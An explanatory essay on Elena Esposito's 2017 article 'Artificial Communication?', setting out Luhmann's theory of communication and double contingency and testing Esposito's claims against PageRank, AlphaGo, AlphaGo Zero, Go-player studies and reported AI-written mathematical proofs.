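# Elena Esposito's 2017 article "Artificial Communication? The Production of Contingency by Algorithms"

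## Luhmann's concept of communication and the question it left about computers

*Artificial Communication?*, by Elena Esposito, is an article in sociological theory about algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow. It was published in August 2017 in the Zeitschrift für Soziologie, a German sociology journal. Esposito argues that the algorithms behind search engines, recommendation lists and voice assistants succeed because they reproduce communication, and that comparing them with human intelligence misdescribes what they do. Her argument raises the question of whether a machine that does not think can be somebody's partner in communication. She works out what the answer would depend on but leaves the question open.

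Esposito's argument depends on a definition of communication she took from Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998). If communication meant transferring a thought from one mind to another, a program without thoughts could not take part in it. Luhmann, a German sociologist, became Bielefeld University's first professor in 1968 and spent the rest of his career there on a general theory of society, called systems theory for short. In that theory, society consists only of communications. People and their thoughts are indispensable to society but belong to its environment. In Tække's paraphrase of Luhmann, explaining society through individuals would be like explaining houses by looking only at the bricks.

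### Three selections and a receiver

The theory's basic term is contingency. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), in their keyword guide *Unlocking Luhmann*, take the term from logic, where something is contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, and so could be otherwise. This differs from the everyday sense of "accidental". A speaker who remarks that it is raining has probably not spoken at random, but her remark is still contingent because she could have mentioned the time or kept quiet.

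Luhmann built communication out of three such choices, which he called selections. The first is the information, such as the fact that it is raining, chosen from everything the speaker could have mentioned. The second is the utterance (*Mitteilung*), the act of conveying the information. The speaker may have her own reasons for this, such as answering a question or hinting that she would rather stay at home. The third is understanding, which in Luhmann's narrow technical sense means that the receiver tells information and utterance apart, and grasps both that it is raining and that somebody chose to say so. Baraldi and colleagues give the example of a grumbling stomach, which people nearby perceive and learn something from. This is not communication, because nobody holds the stomach's owner responsible for having said something.

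Understanding in this sense need not be correct. A listener who mistakes the speaker's motive, or who believes a lie, has still separated the message (the information) from the act of sending it (the utterance) and can respond to either. If someone says it's raining, "It'll stop soon" responds to the information, and "then let's not go" responds to the utterance. Luhmann therefore defines communication from the receiver's end. Esposito observes that a person can write whole books without any communication taking place if nobody reads them. Communication can also occur by mistake, as when someone waves away a fly and an onlooker takes the gesture for a goodbye.

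The contrast is with the transmission model, which goes back to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication of 1948. Shannon's concern was engineering. A source picks one message from a known set, a channel carries it, noise may corrupt it, and the system works if the receiver can reconstruct the message that the source picked. If message *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average information per message, in bits, is

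H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

so that a choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, a choice among eight carries three, and a source that can send only one message carries none. Meaning plays no part in the formula, and a profound message and a nonsensical one can score the same.

Barber, Blanchard and colleagues (2018), a sociologist and several physicists who built a mathematical model on Luhmann's theory, point out in *Expectation-driven interaction* that he too treated information as a selection from a repertoire of possibilities. But he dropped the idea that information travels. Nobody loses information by uttering it, and the receiver produces her own by comparing what she hears with what she thought possible. A match between sender and receiver is therefore no longer the measure of success. This suited Esposito's purpose. Most theories of communication, she noted, expect the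 participants to end up sharing at least part of a thought, and a user cannot share a thought with a program that has none. Luhmann's definition at least leaves open whether the two can communicate.

Communication still requires minds. Esposito gives the example of a geologist, who can interpret layers of rock even though the rock communicates nothing. Communication starts when the geologist writes an article about the layers and someone reads it, and the reader then communicates with the geologist, not with the rock. So there must be someone with a motive to write and someone willing to pay attention. Yet the communication does not consist of their thoughts. The reader has no access to what the geologist was thinking, and may draw from the article something the geologist never had in mind and perhaps does not know. Luhmann concluded that communication depends totally on consciousness and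 is also totally independent of it, a paradox that Esposito admits people often find difficult to accept.

Read strictly, Esposito's example counts against her, because it groups machines with rocks and diseased bodies, which enter communication only when a person reports on them. A pressure gauge belongs in this group. To treat an algorithm as a communication partner, like the geologist who reports on a rock, she needed a criterion that distinguishes partners from informative objects.

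### Double contingency

Luhmann's theory supplies one, known as double contingency. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons introduced the term in 1951 for a difficulty in any encounter between two people. What each should do depends on what the other does, so neither can decide alone. Parsons looked for the solution in norms and symbols that both already share. Luhmann made the problem more abstract and did not presuppose shared norms. His two parties, "ego" and "alter", are black boxes to each other. Each sees what the other does but never how the other came to choose it. Double contingency requires that each could act otherwise, that each takes the other's choosing into account, and that both know this.

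In its pure form, double contingency is a deadlock. Luhmann's formula for it is "I do what you want if you do what I want", and if both parties insist on this, neither can begin. In practice, as Esposito says, someone greets, nods or makes a remark, which gives the other something definite to accept or reject. Almost any first move will do. Baraldi and colleagues argue that the pure form never exists, because the uncertainty itself starts the process that dissolves it. Ego and alter watch each other and form expectations, and a small social system begins to form.

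Barber and colleagues give the example of two business partners who meet in the morning. Each expects a "good morning", and expects the other to expect one. If they quarrelled last time, one of them may wonder whether the greeting will get an answer. Barber and colleagues built a simulation that captures part of this. Two artificial agents take turns sending numbered messages. Each keeps one memory of what it expects of itself and another of what it supposes its partner expects of it, both stored as tables of numbers. But the agents cannot refuse to answer, and Barber and colleagues left out understanding, the selection that completes a communication on Luhmann's definition.

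### The file box

Luhmann had by then described an exchange with a partner that could not think. In *Communication with Zettelkastens* (1981), he reported on 26 years of work with his file box (*Zettelkasten*), a set of wooden drawers full of paper slips. He gave each slip a number and a permanent place instead of sorting the slips by subject. Slip 57/13 came after 57/12, but he could later insert a thought about 57/12 between them as 57/12a, and a thought about 57/12a as 57/12a1. Any slip could refer to any other by its number, and a keyword index helped him find where to start.

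Luhmann wrote that for the first few years such a box is merely a container, from which its owner takes what he put in, and that this changes once it passes a critical mass. One of his examples is the question why museums are empty while exhibitions of Monet or Picasso are overcrowded. He reported that the question linked up with "preference for what is limited in time", and that link begins to explain the difference, whether or not any slip mentions museums. A query could thus return something he had never stored, a relation between slips that the query had picked out. A thousand slips already form 499,500 possible pairs, far more than anyone would link on purpose, and a question asked years later selects among them from an angle the writer did not have when he wrote the slips.

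Esposito also emphasizes that the file box's answers did not exist before the questions. For her, this distinguishes using the box from rereading an old note, which is only remembering, since people do not communicate with themselves however much time has passed. She concedes that the box decides nothing on its own and was presumably a communication partner only for Luhmann. Scholars who consult the slips today communicate with Luhmann through the box.

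Esposito also remarks in a footnote that Luhmann presented the essay as a kind of joke and partly as a provocation. The tone supports her reading, since Luhmann writes as "we", meaning himself and his slip box, and calls the text empirical social research about the two of them. The joke also obscures a gap in his argument. He requires that both partners in communication be able to surprise each other, but his closest attempt to explain how a slip box could be surprised is the remark that a new slip may set off connections inside it. The theory could accommodate one professor and his notes as an exception. Esposito argues that cases in which a person wrongly credits the other side with an intention to communicate have to stay rare, because beyond a certain point people cannot coordinate them. By 2017, with voice assistants and chatbots in daily use, such cases seemed to her to be occurring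 more often.

### The open question of 1997

Luhmann returned to machines in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), the summation of his theory. In a passage that Esposito quotes, he called it an open question "whether work or play with computers can be conceived as communication", and in particular whether double contingency is present on both sides. He also left open whether and how the concept of communication should be changed to include this case. He did think it likely that computers would bring new forms of structural coupling, the theory's term for the way two systems rely on each other without merging. Luhmann died in 1998, leaving the question to others. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, treats the gap as deliberate and takes it as a starting point.

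Esposito had been working towards the 2017 article for years. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she has degrees in sociology and philosophy from Bologna and received a doctorate in 1990 from Bielefeld, where Luhmann still taught. In 1993 she wrote on the computer as medium and machine, in the journal that later published *Artificial Communication?*. Her 1995 paper on illusion and virtuality informs her later remark that a mirror image is virtual without being an illusion, since a mirror with nothing in front of it shows nothing. The idea of virtual contingency grew out of that comparison. In 1997, the year of Luhmann's open question, she published a paper on risk and computers whose subtitle includes the phrase "the problem of the control of the lack of control". She uses the phrase again in the 2017 article to describe the designer's task of building a machine that is unpredictable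 in a controlled way.

By the 2010s Esposito was writing about the web. She cites her 2013 paper on digital prophecies and web intelligence for the suggestion that a society may become smarter by using data in a new way, without anyone having reproduced intelligence. Her 2014 paper on "algorithmic contingency" dealt with how uncertainty is handled online. In 2015 Bielefeld University gave her the visiting chair named after Luhmann. She revised and expanded her inaugural lecture into the article, and by the time it came out she was a full professor at the university.

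### The mind and the data deluge

Esposito was dissatisfied with the two accounts of smart machines current when she wrote. The older one treats artificial intelligence as an imitation of the mind. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to reproduce human intelligence in a machine, either by outright imitation ("strong" AI) or by analogy ("weak" AI). Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle objected that the machines lacked something, such as intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Esposito thought this objection still judged machines by comparison with the individual mind. People also still explained deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, by its resemblance to the brain. She found this curious because researchers admit to knowing so little about the brain.

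The newer account came out of the enthusiasm for Big Data. Companies had learned to turn texts, clicks, moods and locations into figures, and to reuse them for purposes far removed from those for which people had produced them. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine Wired, argued in his essay "The End of Theory" that science as people knew it was becoming obsolete. With all the data and enough computing power, he argued, nobody needs a hypothesis or a causal explanation, because "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier similarly argued in 2013 that an analyst who has data on the whole population (*n* = all) does not need a sample, and can settle for knowing *what* is the case without knowing *why*.

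The critics Esposito lists complained of hidden bias, opacity, confusion between correlation and cause, and apophenia, the seeing of patterns where none exist. Arithmetic supports the charge of apophenia. A table with a thousand unrelated columns has 499,500 pairs of columns, and at the customary 5 per cent threshold about 25,000 of those pairs will look correlated by chance alone. Deciding which correlations matter requires something other than the numbers. Esposito took no position in the dispute. She wanted to know why the idea of information without understanding had come up just then, and what about digital technology made it seem possible.

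## The 2017 argument, step by step

Esposito traces the new interest in information without understanding to the success of programs that understand nothing. She borrows a comparison with flight from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg. People first flew when they stopped building machines that flapped their wings like birds, and in her view computing made its recent advances when engineers stopped trying to reproduce how the mind works. Programs translate from Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language, and other programs recommend films without any knowledge of them.

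Esposito proposes that successful programs reproduce communication, much as an aircraft reproduces flight without reproducing the bird. They answer people's questions with information that is new to them, which makes the programs socially important whether or not they are intelligent. A footnote places the proposal at the end of a longer history. Writing allowed people to communicate without being in the same place, and print allowed them to communicate without knowing of each other. Algorithms apparently allow communication without anyone ever having had the information in mind.

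If Esposito describes her examples correctly, they show that a program can do useful work without understanding. She needed a further argument to show that such a program communicates. A spell checker, another of her examples, underlines a misspelt word much as a gauge registers pressure, and few people would call either a communication partner.

### The watch and the shopping list

Esposito starts with a watch. Its owner learns the time from it, but she clearly isn't communicating with it. She may be curious about how it works, but she doesn't get angry with it for being late or wonder what it intends. The watch also couldn't have shown a different time, since all working watches show the same one. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster observed that when a traditional machine becomes unpredictable, people conclude that it is broken, not creative. Esposito's most important point is that nobody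 uses a watch's indeterminacy to structure their own. In a conversation, a speaker chooses her words knowing that the listener may agree, object or walk away, but a watch's owner has no such possibilities to consider.

Esposito cares much less about whether users know they are dealing with a machine. She cites a 2015 test of the chatbot Xiaoice on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, in which people generally did not care whether they were chatting with a machine. In her view, the question that remains from the Turing test is whether an exchange has the features of communication with a contingent, autonomous partner.

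Esposito argues that a partner of this kind does not need to intend to communicate. One of her examples is the person who waves away a fly and seems to be saying goodbye. She also imagines that the Italian poet Eugenio Montale writes himself a shopping list, and a reader takes it for a poem and publishes an interpretation. Communication has then taken place and will have consequences, whatever Montale intended.

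Esposito sees that both examples are limited, because the person with the fly and the poet were thinking, though not about communicating. An algorithm does not think at all, and its user knows this. Her only precedent for such a partner was Luhmann's file box, so she had to explain how a device that does not think could present its user with contingency.

### Robotic toys and the mirror

The simplest possibility is that the contingency comes from the user. In *Diary*, an essay on her research into people's relationships with machines, Turkle (2006) describes a depressed woman in a nursing home near Boston whose son had broken off contact. The woman had a session with Paro, a robot seal that responds to voices and touch. She came to believe that the robot was depressed too, stroked it, and told it that it was sad and that things were tough. Turkle writes that the woman was trying to comfort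 herself by comforting the robot, which understood nothing.

Esposito worked from Turkle's later book *Alone Together* (2011), and cases like this one fit her account. Children have always played with dolls as if the dolls understood them, projecting their own contingency onto the dolls. A robotic toy makes this projection easier because its behaviour depends on what the child does, so the child can interpret that behaviour as an answer.

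Esposito compares the effect of the toys to a mirror image. A mirror adds a second perspective without adding a second object. A woman can see herself in it as others see her, which may be useful and even surprising, but the image never does anything independently of her. Esposito calls the toys' effect virtual contingency, because users meet their own contingency, reflected by a device, as if it came from outside. They may learn something, enjoy themselves and find company, but there is still only one observer, and Esposito writes that "two cases of simple contingency do not make up double contingency".

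Turkle herself emphasized engagement more than projection. She agreed that children project meanings onto a teddy bear, which does nothing. But a digital doll may cry inconsolably or demand a hug, and a Tamagotchi, a virtual creature on a small screen, dies if its owner neglects it. With such toys, she wrote, "projection gives way to engagement". A review of *Alone Together* in American Scientist likewise mentions the toys' unpredictable responses, which left children confused and theorizing about whether the toys were alive.

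The mirror comparison fits the Tamagotchi poorly, because the toy's hunger was invented by a designer, who could have decided otherwise, rather than by the child. Some of the contingency in these toys therefore comes from neither the user nor other users, and Esposito's account has no separate category for it. The comparison works better for ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. Turkle at first thought ELIZA resembled a Rorschach test, in which people see their own concerns in inkblots.

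Esposito adds that adults do something similar with ordinary computers, but her evidence for this has weakened. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and his colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they gave their ratings on that computer than on another computer or on paper, as if out of politeness. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which presents the first direct replication, reports no such effect. The new result does not affect her point about the toys, but it suggests that the politeness was not a fixed habit.

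### PageRank and the choices of strangers

For Esposito, algorithms that learn go further than the toys. Their users meet the contingency of other people, whose choices the algorithm collects and reworks, rather than their own contingency or the machine's. The web supplies these choices, so she insists that artificial communication would be impossible without it, however sophisticated the algorithm.

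Her main case is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, by Google's founders, Brin and Page, describes how badly search worked before PageRank. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed its own page among the first ten results for its own name. Human editors compiled better lists, but slowly and at great expense. PageRank treats a link as something like a scholarly citation. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, or if a few highly ranked pages do. This definition is circular, since each rank depends on other ranks, but a computer can find the ranks by starting with a guess and recalculating until they settle.

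Three pages are enough to show how it works. Suppose that A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, so that

A = C, B = A/2, C = A/2 + B

and the three ranks add up to 1. The solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, a tie for first place. Now the author of B adds a link to A. B's rank is split between A and C, and the equations become

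A = C + B/2, B = A/2, C = A/2 + B/2

The ranks are now about 0.44 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.33 for C. One author's choice has put A ahead of C, although nobody changed a word on either page. B has also gained slightly because it receives half of A's rank, which has risen.

Brin and Page's published method includes a correction based on an imagined surfer who clicks on links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With their usual setting, the surfer follows a link 85 per cent of the time. In the example, this correction puts C very slightly ahead at first, and the new link then reverses the order.

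| Page | Simple rank before | Simple rank after | Rank with random jumps before | Rank with random jumps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.234 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.397 | 0.333 |

Whoever wrote page B could have linked to something else or to nothing, so the link is contingent in Luhmann's sense. Someone who later searches the web and finds A above C is seeing the effect of that choice, made by a person who knew nothing of her or her question. For Esposito, the genius of the method is that Google's founders did not try to build a program that understood the pages. Instead, in the words of the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom she quotes, "they got everyone else to do it for them".

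Google later added evidence from searchers, such as what they clicked on, how long they read and how they rephrased their queries. Searches now changed the algorithm's behaviour, which in turn affected later searches. Esposito uses an existing term, "googlization", for the spread of this model, in which services organize information using their users' activity instead of relying on editors or experts. She quotes John Giannandrea, a director of engineering at Google, who said that when someone looked up Einstein, Google was not trying to say what was important about Einstein but "what humanity is looking for when they search".

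Her description is accurate for PageRank but not for Google as a whole. Brin and Page explain that their prototype also recorded which words appeared on a page, where they appeared, how close together they were and how large the type was. It gave extra weight to words in large or bold type. It also used anchor text, the words people click on in a link, as a description of the page the link leads to. Esposito mentions anchor text, which supports her case because the description comes from other people. But she says content came into play only later, as a result of the ranking, whereas the prototype indexed the pages' words from the start.

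The difference matters because Esposito's argument depends on the search engine answering a particular person's question. PageRank in its basic form gives each page a single score, regardless of the query or the user. Matching the words of the query makes the results a response to this user, and the links bring in other people's choices. Her argument requires both, but only the links work without regard to content. PageRank is also an odd example of a learning algorithm. Its results change with the data, but its rule is a one-line formula, and in 1998 searches did not change it. The feedback from clicks that came later fits her argument better than PageRank, which she chose to symbolize it.

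### Two definitions

Esposito develops the concept of virtual double contingency from this case. An algorithm reflects to each user the contingency of all the others, as if she looked into a mirror and saw other observers communicating instead of herself. Those observers are not communicating with her, but she receives an answer to her specific question that would not exist if she had not asked.

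She then defines artificial communication as communication that involves an algorithm that someone built and programmed to act as a communication partner. She calls it artificial because a person communicates with somebody's product without communicating with the person who made it. The word does not just mean that somebody produces the communication, since that is true of all communication.

The definition excludes using a corkscrew and reading a book. Someone who works out how to use a corkscrew does not communicate with it or with its maker. Someone who reads a book does communicate, but with the author, so only the object is artificial. Esposito argues that a search engine differs from both because its answer can be attributed only to the algorithm. The engineers did not choose the answer, and the people who supplied the data could not know how anyone would use it.

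### Whose contingency is it?

Esposito writes in her introduction that self-learning machines "develop their own contingency", but near the end she writes that "no algorithm can independently generate contingency". These statements contradict each other unless "their own" means something weaker than "independently generated". Her subtitle, "The Production of Contingency by Algorithms", is compatible with either statement.

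The subtitle makes better sense if it means that algorithms produce contingent results from choices that other people have made. Esposito says algorithms follow instructions and by definition involve no uncertainty, so they can't be a source of open possibilities in the way people are. "Their own" can then refer to the combination of those choices. A ranking built from millions of links expresses a perspective that none of the people who made the links holds, and she says this becomes the perspective of the partner the user deals with. She adds that people can also develop new possibilities by interacting with an algorithm, as Go players did after the program AlphaGo beat one of the best of them, and that the algorithm can process these in turn.

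On this reading, contingency depends on who is observing. The program, the data and the query may completely determine a list of results, and an engineer with access to all three could see that no other list was possible. The user cannot see this, so for her the list could have been different. Luhmann's ego and alter are also black boxes to each other, so the reading fits his theory. It also resembles the interpretation in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on large language models, where the algorithm's contingency is "productive" because its outputs are neither fully predictable nor random. That describes how the results look to the recipient and leaves open where the contingency came from.

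But this reading makes it harder to say what is double about virtual double contingency. Esposito refused to count the child and the robotic toy as double contingency because two simple contingencies do not add up to a double one. The same objection applies to the search engine, since the millions of people who made the links did not know that the user existed. Reflecting millions of people instead of one makes the answers far more informative, but none of those people takes the user's choices into account.

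Esposito's best reply is the feedback loop, in which the algorithm responds to what the user does and the user rephrases the query in response to the results. This meets part of Luhmann's condition. But he also required both parties to know that their choices depend on each other, and only the user knows anything, as Esposito concedes by using the word "virtual".

### Understanding what nobody meant

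A second difficulty is that understanding requires the receiver to distinguish the information from the act of uttering it. The onlooker who misread the wave did this, and so did the reader of Montale's list, because each believed that someone had meant something. Esposito makes this belief a condition of communication. A person who does not intend to tell anyone anything can still take part, provided that the receiver believes they do. People who use a search engine do not believe that anyone meant to tell them anything, so it is unclear what utterance they could be understanding.

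Esposito replies in the section on Google and in several footnotes. She notes that the file box lacks motivation. It responds to queries but does not want to communicate anything, which separates the utterance from the intention to communicate. She also cites Luhmann's remark that a person can choose a behaviour that conveys information "intentionally or unintentionally". This remark helps less because it still assumes that the behaviour belongs to somebody.

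Esposito's main answer is to accept the difficulty and treat it as what is new about algorithms. An utterance still occurs, in the sense that a program selects particular information for the exchange. But users normally have no access to the selection criteria, and these do not guide their understanding. She concludes that understanding "is no longer oriented to the meaning of an utterance". In a footnote, she supports this with Luhmann's statement, in his 1997 book, that the unity of utterance and understanding is abandoned. She adds that any communication still requires both.

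This argument has some merit. A user who gets a strange film recommendation can ask whether the film is any good and also why the service recommended it to her. She has then distinguished the information from its selection, and she can respond to the selection by changing her settings or searching for something else. She can do this without believing that anyone intended the recommendation. If being able to attribute a selection to the algorithm is enough for understanding, then understanding does not require intention.

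Two of Esposito's footnotes give reason to doubt that this is enough. Both use Luhmann's distinction between a first-order observer, who observes things, and a second-order observer, who observes how someone else observes. When she explains why people do not ask what a watch intends, she notes that reading a watch is not second-order observation. Later, when discussing communication with algorithms, she quotes Luhmann's remark that "one is first-order observer again". By her own account, then, someone using a search engine is in one respect like someone reading a watch. She would answer that the search engine, unlike the watch, shows a reworking of what other people have observed. But a printed table of election results also does that, and its readers communicate with whoever published it.

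### What Esposito left undecided

In her conclusion, Esposito leaves open whether interaction with algorithms is communication. Sociologists could treat it as a specific form of communication and amend the concept accordingly, or they could decide that algorithms are not communication partners. Either way, she wants them to describe how these interactions affect communication in society as a whole, starting from double contingency rather than from what goes on in a mind or its artificial counterpart. She also hopes such descriptions will help the people who build algorithms.

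Either decision creates problems for the theory. If sociologists amend the concept of communication, they must accept utterances that nobody intends and a double contingency that only one side is aware of, and they need a new reason for excluding the watch. If they keep the concept as it is, much of what people learn each day comes from exchanges that do not count as communication. Luhmann holds that society consists only of communication, so these exchanges, like the geologist's rocks, would belong to society's environment.

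## The article's claims about machines, tested by later results

Whether sociologists have reason to amend the concept of communication depends partly on what algorithms can do. If a program cannot take account of the person it interacts with, there is little point in looking for double contingency between them. Esposito makes several factual claims about what algorithms can do, most of them about AlphaGo, a program that Google's subsidiary DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other. Some of her claims were wrong when she published them, and later programs have made others harder to defend.

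### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Esposito writes that AlphaGo works out its moves "without making predictions, without a game strategy", without imagining the other player's perspective, and without planning according to the opponent's moves. Silver and colleagues had described the program in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Nature, January 2016), and their description contradicts her claims about prediction and the opponent.

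AlphaGo's policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57 per cent of the time on positions outside its training data. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind used its games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

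A tree search combines the two networks. It simulates possible continuations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries of all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a probability of 0.60, 80 tries and an average result of 0.10, so its score is 0.174. Move B has a probability of only 0.05, but its 20 tries have an average result of 0.20, so its score is 0.224 and the next simulation follows B. Good results can outweigh the network's estimate that a human would rarely play the move. When a simulation reaches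 a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. After many simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The search chooses the opponent's replies by the same formula, with results counted from the opponent's side. A move may win unless the opponent finds the one good reply. If early simulations don't include that reply, the move may be rated highly. Once a simulation includes it, later ones do so more often, and the move's average result falls. AlphaGo then rejects the move because of what the opponent could do, which is planning in any ordinary sense.

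Esposito also says that nobody teaches such a program the rules. But AlphaGo's search needs the rules to determine which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, came closer to her description because it learned Go without a built-in model of how moves change the board. It instead learned to predict what it needed for planning, so it relied on prediction even more than AlphaGo did.

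Esposito's claim is partly right, because AlphaGo had no model of any particular opponent. Its search considered the opponent's possible moves and judged them as AlphaGo would, whoever was playing. That is a real limitation for a sociologist interested in double contingency, but it is much narrower than having no regard for the opponent.

### Possibilities and data

According to Esposito, no algorithm can generate "possibilities that are not implicit in the data supplied". She applies this to a move that Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion, played against AlphaGo in 2016. She writes that the program could probably learn to handle the move, but only after a human had devised it.

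Two months after her article appeared, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a later, larger version won 89 games to 11 against the program that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, earlier that year. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives AlphaGo Zero's playing strength as 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

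If "implicit in the data" means that a program can only recombine what people have already done, AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim, because it was trained without human moves.

The best defence is that the rules of Go count as supplied data, but this would mean that Lee Sedol could not generate new possibilities either. The rules implicitly contain every legal game, including every move he ever made and every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The space of legal games is far too large for anyone to look through. Beheim counts about 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves, while four centuries of recorded games contain only 256 different pairs of opening moves. People usually use "creativity" in Go to mean finding a good move in such a space, and the defence leaves no difference between the player and the program in this respect.

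The claim still rules something out when the question is about the world outside the game. A program cannot learn from self-play whether it is raining in Bielefeld. It needs a report, a sensor or some other source, as does a person in a windowless room. Limited to such questions, the claim fits Esposito's argument that artificial communication depends on the web, because people mostly ask search engines about things that nobody could work out from rules. It does not support a general limit on what algorithms can originate.

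A more recent test comes from mathematics, where a proof must follow from axioms that everyone already has. On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of computing a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas become very long for larger tables. The determinant has a shortcut, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, at least for calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

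In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that Anthropic's proof puts the number of steps for a table with *n* rows at no less than

2^(k · (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(k · (log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant *k*, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing as *n* grows, so the number of steps eventually exceeds *n*², *n*¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of *n*. This is what it means for the permanent to have no efficient shortcut of this kind.

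The proofs fit Esposito's claim in one respect. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both as a "highly nontrivial" compression step followed by diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Diagonalization, which dates from the nineteenth century, means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The companies had trained their models on human writing, including a great deal of mathematics, so AlphaGo Zero remains the cleaner test of whether a machine can do without human examples. But mathematicians had the same axioms and the same technique for more than forty years without finding a proof. They had also developed a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to work on a closely related question about the permanent and the determinant, and neither proof uses it.

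Aaronson notes that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Although the theorem is necessarily true, it could evidently be proved in different ways, so each proof was contingent in Luhmann's sense, meaning that it could have been otherwise. Esposito could reply that this contingency came from the people whose mathematics the models had learned. That reply is hard to test, and it would apply equally to a mathematician who had learned from her teachers.

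### Moves 37 and 78

People had to learn from these machines' results before they could use them. On the same day that the two proofs came out, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points of a network. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, which they then verified, simplified and clarified. Of Esposito's 2017 claims about machines, the one that has held up best is that people can learn from algorithms things nobody knew before.

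Her example is the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in Seoul, which AlphaGo won four games to one. In the second game, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators, who at first had trouble seeing its purpose. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. Lee lost the first three games but won the fourth, on 13 March, in which AlphaGo's play deteriorated after his unexpected move 78.

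Esposito says that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 78, while *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* gives the same figure for move 37. Press reports at the time gave it for both moves. The figure is AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to choose the move, not a count of how often people play such moves. In Esposito's account, AlphaGo makes no predictions about human behaviour, but the figure she cites is one.

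Her chronology is also doubtful. She writes that Go players rethought their strategies in light of move 37 and improved dramatically, and that Lee produced move 78 "following this revision". The two moves were only three days apart. Lee may have learned something from the earlier game, but Go players in general had not had time to revise their strategies.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a program stronger than any human estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own preferred move. If the chances were 48 and 50 per cent, the human had given up two percentage points. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns. Human decisions improved markedly after programs stronger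 than any human appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

A rise over time could have other causes, such as better training or more games on the internet. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that help to narrow them down. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained most. Shin and colleagues compared players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, with players who did. Only those with access improved significantly, which makes it much more plausible that the programs caused the change.

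One complication in the method is that when a program grades human moves, a player who copies the program gets a better grade whether or not she understands the move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans and a program similar to AlphaGo Zero choose the same move. The grades still measure the quality of play, because these programs win, but better grades alone don't show whether a player understood a move or remembered it. Shin and colleagues' finding about new moves suggests understanding, though a move that is new in the records of human games may be one the player had recently seen a program make.

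Beheim found a much smaller effect on openings. The study covers 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and follows the first two moves, which largely determine what kind of opening develops. Beheim measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two years have the same mix of openings and 1 when they have no opening in common. The divergence rose sharply in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Players revived a few rare openings but did not develop any major new family of them. Openings diversified far more in the early twentieth century, when young Japanese professionals experimented with radically new ones.

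These findings are compatible because players can keep the same first two moves and still play the rest of the game better. Move 37 came well after the opening moves that Beheim counted. The studies support Esposito's claim that people learned from the programs, but the word "dramatically" overstates how much the openings changed.

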